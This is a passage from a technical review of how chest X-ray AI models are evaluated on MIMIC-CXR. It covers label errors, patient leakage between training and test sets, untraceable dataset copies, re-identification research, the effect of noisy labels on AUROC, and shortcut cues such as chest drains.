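Pneumonia labels were much more consistent with their name, at 89.5%, and bronchitis, arthritis and scoliosis labels were almost entirely consistent with theirs. Applying a stricter rule to each image's own admission reduced the share of images labeled "lung cancer" from 26.8% to 3.5%. Bui and colleagues wrote the stricter definitions themselves, and no clinician checked them against the patients' records. Even a correct code may describe something a chest X-ray can't show, such as a broken wrist.

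### A lookup table that nearly matched the best model

Before the audit, the team had used this cohort to compare ways of training models on rare conditions. They measured performance with F2, a relative of F1 that gives sensitivity more weight than positive predictive value (PPV):

F2 = 5 × (PPV × sensitivity) / (4 × PPV + sensitivity)

For the invented effusion model described earlier, with a PPV of 0.64 and a sensitivity of 0.80, F2 is 0.76. F2 suits screening, where missing a disease is worse than a false alarm, but it inflates the scores of models that flag too many studies. A model that called all 1,000 of those studies positive would have a sensitivity of 1, a PPV of 0.10 and an F2 of 0.36, even if it had no ability to recognize effusion. An F2 score therefore has to be compared with the score for calling every study positive.

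In the first comparison, Bui and colleagues assigned images to development and test sets at random, without regard to patient. The best models used no images and had an average F2 of 0.737 over the eight conditions. Their only inputs were eleven facts from the hospital record, including age, temperature, blood counts and whether the patient smoked. The best models using images alone scored 0.283, about the same as calling everything positive (0.282). A reader would have concluded that the hospital record was very informative and the X-ray useless.

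The eleven facts were also the same in all of a patient's images, and few patients shared the same combination, so it worked almost like a patient number. To test how much this mattered, the team built a lookup table, which involved no learning. Each test image was given the labels of the first development image with the same eleven values. If there was no match, its labels were all set to negative. The table had a match for 78.6% of the test images and scored 0.717, only 0.020 below the best model.

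The team then divided the test images by whether the patient also appeared in the development data. The records-only models scored 0.930 on patients who did and 0.322 on new patients, slightly below the 0.335 they would have scored by labeling every new patient positive. The models had learned to identify individual patients and reproduce their labels, which does not work for new patients.

Bui and colleagues repeated the experiment with different labels and with patients kept apart. The scores below are for models that used only the eleven facts:

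| Source of labels | Images split at random | Patients kept apart | Everything called positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published cohort | 0.791 | 0.280 | 0.282 |
| Codes from the image's own admission | 0.421 | 0.294 | 0.291 |
| CheXpert labels from the radiology report | 0.394 | 0.373 | 0.370 |

Most of the inflation came from the copied labels. When each image had its own admission's labels, recognizing the patient helped much less, and with report-derived labels it hardly helped at all. The last row isn't a clean comparison, because the report-derived labels also cover different conditions, but it suggests that a random split of MIMIC-CXR images won't always inflate scores this much. The inflation was so large here because the errors in the labels and the split reinforced each other.

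The ranking reversed when no patient was in both the training and test sets and the stricter labels were used. The best image-only model scored 0.240 and the records-only model 0.193, against 0.186 for calling everything positive. The image model's general training had included nearly all of these images, without labels, so its advantage may be overstated. A simple rule that predicted a disease if the hospital had coded it at any earlier admission beat both models, scoring 0.337. This is unsurprising for chronic disease, but the published cohort had left out these earlier codes.

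Correcting the "lung cancer" label also raised the same image model's AUROC from 0.650 to 0.818. The original label covered cancer anywhere in the body, while the corrected one covered only cancers that began in the lung. The model's lower score was therefore partly due to the original label including cancers outside the chest.

The inflated scores come from the team's own first run, so they don't show how far the earlier study's results were off. But anyone using the published labels would get the same errors. Bui and colleagues could find these errors because the original images and hospital records still exist, with matching patient numbers.

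### Copies on sharing platforms

For most copies, nobody has done such an audit. Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2024), in *Copycats*, looked for copies of popular medical imaging datasets on Kaggle and Hugging Face, two websites where users share data. On Hugging Face they found a version of MIMIC-CXR with no documentation and no reference to its source. Their search of Kaggle in October 2024 gave these counts:

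| Original dataset | Related datasets on Kaggle | With a license | With any description |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 13 | 46% | 23% |
| CheXpert | 47 | 19% | 11% |
| ChestX-ray14 | 47 | 60% | 98% |

The search matched dataset names, so it missed copies under other names and included a few trained models. The 13 MIMIC-CXR entries total 62 GB, compared with 554 GB for the original. Most are therefore probably subsets or downsized images, which are harder to trace than a complete copy.

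The license stated on a copy of a dataset may be wrong. The MIMIC-CXR entries listed four types of license, but the original has only one, so at least three of the four can't be the one PhysioNet issued. A user who sees a permissive license on Kaggle may believe that resharing is allowed when the uploader had no right to allow it.

Kaggle also gives each dataset a "usability" score, which affects its place in search results. The score counts completed fields, even if the answers are vague, so a dataset can score 100% with "uses internet sources" as its origin and "never" as its update frequency. Users often have to download the whole dataset to find out whether a copy still has patient numbers.

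Other medical image datasets can have far more copies than chest X-ray datasets do. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues counted 640 Kaggle datasets related to ISIC, a collection of skin images used to detect melanoma. The Kaggle versions take up 2.35 TB, compared with 38 GB for the original. Some versions with about 13,000 downloads listed no source or license.

Some health datasets have no known original. In July 2026 a university news release reported that researchers had built medical prediction models on data of unknown origin. The release was based on *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance in clinical prediction model* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026), which concerns two Kaggle datasets on stroke and diabetes. These contain tables, not X-rays. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*, Gibson came across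 them while looking for data for a doctorate and could find no information about where they came from.

Gibson and colleagues found 125 studies that had built prediction models on these two datasets. There was evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice, and a medical device patent cited one. According to a news release from the Australian university QUT (2026), the datasets met none of nine criteria for describing where data come from, and journals have retracted seven of the studies.

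MIMIC-CXR is in a better position because its origin is known, and a researcher who doubts a copy can go back to the original on PhysioNet. The stroke and diabetes case mainly shows that people will use a dataset without a known source and journals will publish the results. Removing a dataset doesn't necessarily stop its use either. Kaggle took down a separate set of stroke images, many of which showed people with Bell's palsy instead. Researchers have continued to use it, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*.

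### Merged COVID-19 collections

The COVID-19 pandemic led to a rush of merged chest X-ray datasets. Hospitals, companies and volunteers published small collections of COVID-19 images, and researchers combined these with older X-rays to get enough cases and a comparison group. A PubMed search found more than 1,000 papers on using deep learning to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays, according to *Creating strong predictive models in oncology*.

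In 2021 Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed 62 papers that used machine learning on chest X-rays or CT scans to detect COVID-19 or predict its course. They found none of the models fit for clinical use. Among other problems, they described "Frankenstein" datasets, which people had assembled from other datasets and republished under a new name. If two such datasets share a source, a team can train a model on one and test it on the other without knowing that the same images are in both. The team may then take the result as evidence that the model works on images from a new hospital, when the model has already seen some of the test images in training.

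Comparing files finds exact duplicates fairly easily, but it misses images that have been resized or converted, and different X-rays of the same person. In *Few-Shot Fingerprinting Subject Re-Identification in 3D-MRI and 2D-X-Ray*, Alves, Gorgi Zadeh and colleagues (2025) propose finding overlaps by the patient's anatomy instead. They trained a neural network to give similar numerical descriptions to images of the same person. Given one reference image for each of 1,000 people in ChestX-ray14, it matched other images to the right person 92.3% of the time.

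That should be good enough to flag suspicious overlaps for a person to check. But Alves and colleagues tested X-rays only within ChestX-ray14. Matching across merged datasets will probably be harder, because the copies may differ in size, contrast and cropping. Most people in one dataset also have no match in the other, so the program has to detect when no match exists.

### Access terms and consent

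Johnson and colleagues report that the hospital's ethics board approved sharing the MIMIC-CXR data and waived informed consent, so no patient gave individual permission for the release. Boards can grant such waivers when the risk to patients is low and asking everyone would be impractical. Asking would have been very difficult here because the dataset covers tens of thousands of patients, many of them treated years earlier.

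Other safeguards therefore have to provide some of the protection that consent would otherwise provide. The makers removed identifying details, and only people who have taken the training course and signed the agreement get access. Besides banning sharing, the PhysioNet agreement requires users to keep the data secure and not to try to identify anyone. Users who find information that might identify someone have to report where it is, and users who publish results have to release their code.

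People can download a copy from an open website without taking the course or signing the agreement that PhysioNet requires. PhysioNet doesn't know who they are, so it can't tell them about a problem. This matters because the dataset's makers removed identifying details very well but not perfectly. If a user reports a leftover name, the makers can delete it from the next version, but it will remain in every earlier copy.

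The restriction on sharing makes it harder to publish derived datasets, but a team can still release the new dataset through PhysioNet under the same terms, as was done with MIMIC-CXR-JPG. Or it can do as Bui and colleagues did and publish only the code, so that others with access can rebuild the dataset. Code also records how the labels were made, although the missing step in the cohort that Bui and colleagues audited shows that the record has to be complete.

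ChestX-ray14 raises fewer questions about access because the NIH lets anyone download it. But in 2017, Google and the NIH canceled the release of 100,000 chest X-rays two days before publication, after the NIH found that the images still contained personal information. *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature* (Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues, 2021) describes the cancellation and shows that removing identifying text from an X-ray doesn't make it anonymous.

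### Recognizing a patient from an X-ray

Packhäuser and colleagues trained a neural network to decide whether two chest X-rays show the same person. They tested it on 100,000 pairs of images from ChestX-ray14, half of them same-patient pairs. It classified 95.6% of the pairs correctly, with an AUROC of 0.994. The network relied mainly on anatomy, especially the shape of the lungs and ribs. A related version recognized 86% of same-patient pairs taken twelve years apart. The method also worked on images from Stanford's CheXpert, with an AUROC of 0.987.

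Half of the test pairs were matches, but in a real search almost none would be. The network wrongly matched 1.8% of the pairs from different people. At that rate, comparing one X-ray with all 112,120 images in ChestX-ray14 would give about 2,000 false matches. Ranking the images by similarity works much better. In a separate test, the top-ranked image belonged to the right patient 99.6% of the time.

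Later work found similar results for MIMIC-CXR. Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards All-in-One Medical Image Re-Identification*, trained one model to recognize patients from several kinds of medical image. On MIMIC-CXR, which they call "MIMIC-X", its first choice was right 96.89% of the time. They included only patients with at least two images, so there was always a correct answer.

None of these systems can produce a name from an X-ray. An attacker would need another X-ray of the patient with the name attached, for example from a leak at a different hospital. If a system matched that X-ray to an image in MIMIC-CXR, the attacker would learn what the radiologist wrote and get the patient's ID number. An attacker who also had access to MIMIC-IV could use that number to find the patient's hospital records. This attack is realistic but difficult, and none of these papers reports that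 anyone has used it against a real patient.

Removing patient numbers from a copy therefore does little to protect patients, because someone with a matching program can still group many of the images by person. A user who only wants a fair test split may not know how to do this.

Altering the images themselves only partly prevents someone from linking X-rays of the same patient. Paul, Shovo and Sidibé (2026), in *LAPIS*, describe a method that tries to isolate the part of an image's encoding that identifies the patient and replace it with a mixture from two other people. They trained new matching programs on the altered images, as a determined attacker would. The AUROC for linking an image to a different X-ray of the same patient fell from 0.974 to 0.791, still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

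The alteration also made the images less useful for training diagnostic models. Models trained on the altered images had an average AUROC of 0.786 on real X-rays, compared with 0.812 for models trained on the originals. About half of that loss came from encoding and reconstructing the images. The anonymization itself reduced performance most clearly for emphysema, probably because the method disturbs faint textures. Such methods also can't protect images that people have already downloaded.

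Reports can also help link records. In *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models*, Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2026) consider a hospital that publishes X-rays but restricts access to the reports. They assume that an attacker has obtained the reports separately and uses a public AI model to match them to the images. On the ReXGradient-160K dataset, the best model chose the right report for only 0.40% of the images.

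An attacker can use only the most confident matches, though. When the team narrowed the reports by sex, age group and view and kept the 100 most confident matches, 68% were right. This fell to 37% when they searched the whole dataset instead of only its test portion. On MIMIC-CXR, narrowing the reports in the same way raised the share of correct matches among the 1,000 most confident from 0.85% to 14.94%.

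This attack adds little for authorized users of MIMIC-CXR, who already have the images and reports together. It is more relevant to datasets such as ChestX-ray14, whose reports remain private. It also makes decisions about metadata harder, because researchers need sex, age and view to check how a model performs on different patients, but each added detail reduces the number of people a record could describe. When the team also used the year of the X-ray, which ReXGradient-160K publishes, 99 of the 100 most confident matches were correct.

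## How do label errors change a measured score?

Label errors unrelated to the image pull a model's AUROC toward 0.5, but the better of two models still scores higher. Errors that follow a pattern are worse, because a model can learn the pattern and raise its score by repeating the mistakes. Two further problems with MIMIC-CXR's official test set are that its 3,269 studies come from only 293 patients and that those patients are sicker than the others in the dataset.

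### Errors unrelated to the image

Let a be the share of labeled positives who don't have the disease, and b the share of labeled negatives who do. Assume that label errors don't depend on the image once the patient's true state is fixed, so that mislabeled healthy patients look like other healthy patients, and likewise for sick patients. Occasional typing errors would fit this assumption.

AUROC compares a random labeled positive with a random labeled negative. Each such pair is one of four kinds, depending on whether the two labels are right. Take a = 0.2, b = 0.1 and a model whose true AUROC is 0.90:

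| The labeled positive is really | The labeled negative is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the labeled positive scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | Healthy | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Healthy | Healthy | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Diseased | Diseased | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Healthy | Diseased | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.10 |

When both patients are healthy or both are diseased, the model's ranking matches the labels half the time, by chance. When both labels are wrong, a correct ranking is scored as an error. The products of the last two columns add up to 0.648 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.002 = 0.78, so a model with a true AUROC of 0.90 has a measured AUROC of 0.78.

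The same sum with letters, writing A for the true AUROC, is:

(1 − a)(1 − b)A + ½[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b] + ab(1 − A)

It simplifies to:

observed AUROC = 1/2 + (1 − a − b)(true AUROC − 1/2)

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove this result in a slightly different form and show that few other measures behave so simply. Correcting plain accuracy, for example, generally requires knowing the error rates.

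By this formula, even a model that is always right has a measured AUROC of only 0.85 on these labels. Two models with true AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.86 score 0.78 and 0.752, which keeps them in the right order but shrinks the gap from 0.04 to 0.028. The random variation from the choice of test cases doesn't shrink with the gap, so it takes about twice as many cases to tell the two models apart. Adding cases makes the score more precise but doesn't correct it, so a test on a million studies would still put the first model's AUROC at 0.78 instead of 0.90.

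In principle, one can use the formula to calculate the true value from the observed one, but a and b are rarely known well enough. The two radiologists in Rafferty and colleagues' review rejected 45% and 30% of the positive effusion labels they checked. If b is 0.1 and the observed AUROC is 0.78, setting a to 0.30 gives a true AUROC of 0.97. Setting a to 0.45 gives 1.12, which is impossible, so either the error rates or the assumption of unrelated errors would have to be wrong in that case.

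### The same labeler on two groups of patients

The quantities a and b are not fixed properties of a labeler, because they also depend on how common the disease is. Suppose a labeler correctly marks 90% of the patients who have a disease and wrongly marks 3% of those who don't. Apply it to two groups of 10,000 studies, and test a model whose true AUROC is 0.90 in both:

| | Disease in 20% of studies | Disease in 4% of studies |
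|---|---|---|
| Correct positive labels | 1,800 | 360 |
| False positive labels | 240 | 288 |
| a | 0.118 | 0.444 |
| Missed cases | 200 | 40 |
| b | 0.025 | 0.004 |
| Observed AUROC | 0.84 | 0.72 |

The model and the labeler are equally good in both groups, yet the measured AUROC differs by 0.12. Fytas and colleagues chose AUROC because it doesn't depend on how common a disease is, as long as the scores of the positives and of the negatives stay the same. Noisy labels break that condition because, when the disease is rare, a larger share of the people labeled positive are healthy.

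For a rare disease, false positive labels cause nearly all of the drop in AUROC. If the labeler missed half of the 400 cases in the second group but never marked a healthy patient, b would be about 0.02 and the observed AUROC would be 0.89. Pneumothorax has a positive label in only 4% of MIMIC-CXR studies. In the 687 reports that a radiologist labeled by hand, missed negations alone made at least 24% of the positive pneumothorax labels false. If those errors were unrelated to the image, they would lower a true AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.80, even with no missed cases.

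### Errors that follow a pattern

Many errors in chest X-ray labels correlate with how the image looks. For example, reports on intensive care patients often leave out an enlarged heart that hasn't changed, and those patients' X-rays look different from those of outpatients. A model trained on such labels can learn to give a low probability of an enlarged heart when an image looks like one of a series taken at the bedside. This raises its score on a test set whose labels have the same omissions.

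In an invented example, the reference standard labels 200 of 1,000 studies positive and 800 negative. The disease is actually present in 160 of the studies labeled positive and 80 of those labeled negative, so the error rates are the same as before, a = 0.2 and b = 0.1.

If a model reproduces the labels exactly, its AUROC against them is 1.00. But it correctly classifies only 160 of the 240 patients who truly have the disease, a sensitivity of 66.7%, and 720 of the 760 who don't, a specificity of 94.7%. For a model that only answers yes or no, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so its true AUROC is 0.81.

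A model that is always right flags all 240 diseased patients. Measured against the labels, it appears to miss 40 cases and to raise 80 false alarms. Its sensitivity is 80%, its specificity 90% and its AUROC 0.85, so it loses to the worse model by a wide margin. A third model, which is right except that it repeats half of the errors of each kind, falls in between:

| Model | AUROC against the labels | AUROC against the truth |
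|---|---|---|
| Repeats every label error | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Repeats half of the label errors | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Always right | 0.85 | 1.00 |

A model that sees only images will not reproduce every label error, since some depend on a radiologist's choice of words. But each error it does repeat raises its measured score and lowers the score it would get against correct labels. A developer who keeps the version that scores best on a test set with these errors will therefore tend to select unknowingly for models that repeat them.

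A model given the report text can come very close to the first row. In *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, Shahid and Iqbal (2026) used CheXbert, the neural network labeler, to label five conditions in 15,000 studies from the ReXGradient-160K dataset. A classifier given only the report text had an average AUROC of 0.979, while one given two images per study had 0.694. The text AUROC stayed above 0.973 even after the names of the conditions and their synonyms were removed from the reports. The image score could have been higher, because the network that processed the images was trained on everyday photographs and never adapted to X-rays. Still, when a model receives both images and reports, and the labels come from those same reports, a near-perfect score may only show that the model can recover the labels from the text.

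Label errors can also lower a score less than the formula predicts, even without any learned habit, if they fall mainly on borderline images. A healthy person with a false positive label for effusion may have a blurred corner of the lung that looks like fluid. In the table of four kinds of pair, the labeled positive would then score higher more than half the time in the two kinds with one wrong label. Suppose it does so in 70% of those pairs, and in half of the pairs with two wrong labels. The observed AUROC becomes 0.84 instead of 0.78. Using the formula to correct for such errors would therefore overstate how good the model is.

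### How much scores change on real chest X-rays

The tables in the 2026 study by Fytas and colleagues show how much a change of labels moves the scores. These are average AUROCs over all the models tested:

| Condition | MIMIC-CXR, image labels | MIMIC-CXR, findings labels | MIMIC-CXR, impression labels | Cambridge, image labels | Cambridge, report labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.65 and 0.68 |
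| Consolidation | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| Lung opacity | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.73 and 0.74 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.80 and 0.78 |
| Mean of the four | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.72 and 0.72 |

(Cambridge has two report figures because two people labeled the reports.)

The averages understate the effect for good models, because they include several models that were never trained for some of these conditions and score exactly 0.50 on them with any labels. The ten models the team had trained further on MIMIC-CXR labels each averaged 0.81 or 0.82 over the four conditions against the image labels, but between 0.69 and 0.73 against the report labels. The part of the score above 0.5 shrinks by about a third, which is what the formula gives when a and b add up to 0.3, so the loss in the invented example is realistic.

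However, a and b may not actually add up to 0.3 in these reports, because the label errors are related to the images. Atelectasis in Cambridge is the clearest example. If the report labels were the image labels with unrelated errors added, no model that does better than guessing could score higher against the report labels than against the image labels. But one version of GLoRIA had an AUROC of 0.73 against the image labels and 0.77 and 0.81 against the two sets of report labels. The image labels for atelectasis may be noisier, since the two image readers hardly agreed on it. GLoRIA had also learned from report-derived labels, so it may have picked up the radiologists' way of deciding what counts as atelectasis.

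Part of the gap arises because the team left uncertain labels out of the scoring, so each reference standard covers a slightly different set of cases. Across twelve conditions in Cambridge, the image labels include 248 uncertain values and the report labels only 80. Leaving out uncertain cases removes many of the hardest ones, which benefits the image labels more. The size of this effect can't be worked out from the published scores.

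### An earlier warning from photographs

The best-known study of wrong test labels, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio, none of them medical. An algorithm flagged items whose labels conflicted with a model's predictions. Five online workers then reviewed each flagged item or, in the largest sets, each item in a sample of those flagged. The team estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. In ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images.

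Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it greatly changed their ranking on the 1,428 images for which the workers agreed on a better label. On those images, NASNet, a large network, ranked first with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a small network, went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues think that larger models are better at learning the systematic mistakes in the labels, and that developers may also have favored designs that scored well on those mistakes.

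Some of this reversal is unavoidable, because every original label in this subset is wrong and a model that agrees with one can't also agree with its correction. The result for the whole test set is more useful. If the share of wrong labels there rose from 2.9% to about 9%, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels but still score lower on the original ones.

The 9% figure doesn't apply to chest X-rays, because an ImageNet photograph has one label out of a thousand possible ones, while a chest X-ray has fourteen separate labels, most of them blank. But label errors are no rarer in chest X-rays. Radiologists in Rafferty and colleagues' study rejected more than 40% of the labels they reviewed, nearly all of them positive.

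The 3.3% is also a low estimate. When experts checked 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the algorithm had not flagged, they found problems with 16% of the labels, often because a second object fitted another category. That raised the ImageNet estimate to nearly 20%. Any audit that reviews only labels that differ from a model's predictions, including the Med-PaLM 2 review of MIMIC-CXR, will miss errors in the same way.

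### Noisy training labels are a different problem

Developers often defend report-derived labels by pointing out, with good evidence, that neural networks tolerate errors in their training data. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognize handwritten digits and added up to 100 randomly labeled examples for each correctly labeled one. The best network still got more than 90% of the test digits right. On a harder set of small photographs, with ten random labels for each correct one, accuracy was 85%.

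Training still works because random errors are spread across different answers and largely cancel out, while the correct labels consistently favor the right one. However, noisier labels require more data. With ten random labels for each correct one, the digit network needed about 2,000 correctly labeled examples to reach 90%, and with fifty it needed about 10,000. Training also worked when errors favored particular wrong answers, as long as the right answer remained the most common one.

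The noise formula gives another reason for the tolerance, because a higher AUROC on the noisy labels always means a higher true AUROC as long as a and b add up to less than 1. A developer who trains for the best ranking on noisy labels is therefore also training for the best ranking of real disease, without having to know a or b. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result about classification. If there are two classes, errors are equally likely in both directions, and fewer than half of the labels are wrong, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan) gives similar guarantees for some errors that depend on the image, again given enough data.

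Chest X-ray labels don't meet the easiest of these conditions. In the 500 Stanford studies, two thirds of the enlarged hearts had no matching report label, so an enlarged heart was more likely to be labeled wrongly than correctly. Only 4% of normal hearts had the label, so the errors were far from equally likely in both directions. A model trained on such labels could still rank enlarged hearts above normal ones, because enlarged hearts have the label more often. But its probabilities would be far too low, and a threshold of 50% would miss most of the enlarged hearts.

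Newer tests with medical images are less encouraging than the one with digits. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training methods, most of them designed to cope with wrong labels, on seven medical datasets. Four of the datasets had artificial errors added, and the other three, including Stanford's CheXpert, already contained real errors. Performance dropped substantially when there were many errors or when the errors were real. Some diseases are also much rarer than others, which makes it harder to distinguish mislabeled cases from unusual ones.

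For common conditions in MIMIC-CXR, though, the defense is fairly convincing, because the ten models that averaged 0.81 or 0.82 against image labels had all trained on labels derived from reports.

A network's tolerance of wrong training labels doesn't help when the test labels are wrong. Rolnick and colleagues could measure that tolerance only because they tested their networks on data with correct labels. In their noisiest training set, only about 11 of every 101 labels were right. On a test set labeled that badly, a perfect network would have had an accuracy of about 11%.

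In training, a network learns what many examples have in common, so a single wrong label has little influence. In testing, each prediction is compared with its own label, so a wrong label either counts against a correct prediction or rewards an incorrect one. The tolerance of neural networks for wrong labels is therefore a good argument for training on labels from software, but not for testing on them. Irvin and colleagues trained on software labels for the Stanford data and tested on labels from radiologists.

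### The official test split

The recommended split in MIMIC-CXR-JPG goes by patient, so a model tested on it hasn't trained on other X-rays of the same people, and using the same split makes results easier to compare. Johnson and colleagues give these figures for the three parts:

| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies | 222,758 | 1,808 | 3,269 |
| Patients | 64,586 | 500 | 293 |
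| Studies per patient | 3.4 | 3.6 | 11.2 |
| Studies with a finding | 76.5% | 77.1% | 89.1% |
| Patients with a finding | 68.4% | 68.8% | 98.3% |

The validation patients are a random sample. The test set contains all studies from the patients whose reports the radiologist labeled by hand to test the labelers. Those 687 reports had to cover the rarer conditions too, so their selection favored sick patients. It also favored patients with many studies, because each additional report gave a patient another chance of being picked.

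(The share of studies with a finding is higher than one would expect when a third of the dataset has the label "No Finding". A study that shows only a tube or a pacemaker can have that label, and probably counts here as having a finding.)

This selection is sensible for testing software that reads text, but less suitable for estimating how well an image model would do on the hospital's patients. A model's score could drop between validation and test simply because the test patients are different, though such a drop is usually suspected to mean that the developers tuned the model too closely to the validation data.

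Johnson and colleagues released a radiologist's labels for only about a fifth of the 3,269 test studies, and those labels come from reports, not images. The other test studies, like the rest of the dataset, have only the software's labels. A score on the official test set therefore mostly measures agreement with the software.

### Eleven studies per patient

Repeated X-rays of one person provide less evidence than X-rays of different people, so a test set with 3,269 studies is effectively smaller than it sounds. If a model mistakes a woman's unusually shaped heart for an enlarged one, it will probably make the same mistake on her next ten X-rays. Her radiologists may also leave the same old finding out of report after report, so label errors can repeat too.

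Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of studies per patient and r is the correlation between results from the same patient. A patient's later studies are as informative as studies of new patients when r is 0, and add nothing when r is 1. Dividing the number of studies by the design effect gives the number of independent studies that would be equally informative.

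With m = 11.2 and r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 10.2 × 0.3 = 4.06, and 3,269 / 4.06 is about 800. The value of r here is an assumption. It will differ between conditions, and is probably higher for a permanently enlarged heart than for a pneumothorax, which may be gone in a few days:

| r | Design effect | Equivalent independent studies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3,269 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | about 1,600 |
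| 0.3 | 4.1 | about 800 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | about 540 |
| 1 | 11.2 | about 290 |

The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect. If a model is right in 80% of the test studies, the usual calculation gives a margin of about 1.4 percentage points. With r = 0.3, the margin is about 2.8 points. It is wider still for a single uncommon condition, because only patients who have the condition count toward the model's sensitivity, and there may be a few dozen. The design effect formula also assumes that every patient has the same number of studies. If a few patients contribute very many, as is likely here, the margin is wider than the formula gives.

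Researchers can avoid guessing r by resampling whole patients. Shahid and Iqbal had 1,349 test studies from 1,136 patients. They drew 1,136 patients at random with replacement, included all of each patient's test studies, and calculated the AUROC. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the spread of the results as the margin of error. To compare two models, they used the same draws for both. Their method of combining images and text beat a simpler one by 0.003 in AUROC, with a margin of error from −0.004 to 0.010, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

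Their test set has only 1.2 studies per patient, so the precaution made little difference. It would matter far more on the official MIMIC-CXR split. Fytas and colleagues took most of their 735 MIMIC-CXR images from the hand-labeled part of that split, which has about 2.3 reports per patient, but they resampled single studies. If r is 0.3, their margins of error for MIMIC-CXR should be nearly a fifth wider than published, which makes the order of their nearly tied models even less reliable.

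### Prevalence and predictive value

A test set with too many sick patients also changes how trustworthy a model's answers appear. Positive predictive value (PPV) depends on sensitivity, specificity and the share of studies with the condition, p:

PPV = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

Negative predictive value is the counterpart for studies the model doesn't flag: the share of them that really are clear. Suppose a model is meant to separate X-rays with any finding from clear ones, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% everywhere:

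| Patients | Share with a finding | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official test set | 89.1% | 97% | 49% |
| Training set | 76.5% | 94% | 71% |
| Invented screening program | 10% | 33% | 99% |

On the official test set, about half of the X-rays that the model classifies as clear have a finding, so the developers might decide against using it to sort out normal X-rays. On patients like those in the training set, 29% of its clear results would be wrong. In the screening program, its clear results are almost always right, but two out of three of its alarms are false.

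The effect is large for single conditions too. The radiologist marked pleural effusion as present in 270 of the 687 hand-labeled reports (39%), while the software marks it in 23% of all studies. For a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the PPV would be 84% on the hand-labeled studies and 71% on the whole dataset. If a paper reports only F1 or PPV on the official test set, a hospital can therefore learn little from it about how many false alarms to expect. With the sensitivity and specificity, the hospital could estimate this using its own value of p.

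Even that calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in every group of patients, and they often aren't. People who have had eleven chest X-rays may have larger effusions than people who come in once with a cough, and larger effusions are easier to see, which raises a model's score. But almost all of the test patients have something wrong with their chests at some point, so the model has to tell an effusion from scars, collapsed lung and old surgery more often than from a healthy chest, which lowers its score. The overall test-set figures aren't enough to tell which effect is stronger.

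## Can a model score well without seeing the disease?

Even if every label is correct, a model can score well without recognizing the disease. It may respond to something that usually accompanies the disease, such as a treatment or one hospital's style of image. A model that answers questions in words may not need the image at all. A model may also have been trained on the test images. Researchers can test for each of these problems, but the tests don't show whether a cue is medically reasonable.

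### The chest drain

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by putting a tube through the chest wall to let the air out. This chest drain shows on later X-rays as a long, pale line, which is much easier to find than the thin edge of a collapsed lung. Some of the images labelled positive in ChestX-ray14 were taken after treatment. Partly for this reason, *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeats its main test on another collection, SIIM-ACR, in which a radiologist outlined each pneumothorax.

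Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, showed how much the drain can matter. A radiologist looked through the mistakes of a network trained on ChestX-ray14 and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The radiologist then marked the drains in the test set:

| Pneumothorax cases | Share of cases | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
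|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 80% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a drain | 20% | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| All | 100% | 0.87 | – |

They call the general problem hidden stratification. One label covers several kinds of case, the model does worse on some of them, and the overall score mostly reflects the common kinds. Here the model does worst on patients with an untreated pneumothorax. These patients need it most, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a drained one is already under control.

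The gap doesn't prove that the network relied on drains. Doctors often leave a small pneumothorax undrained, and small ones are harder to see, so a model that didn't use drains might also do worse on images without them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also don't explain why the overall AUROC is 0.87. If both groups had the same negative images, it would be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91.

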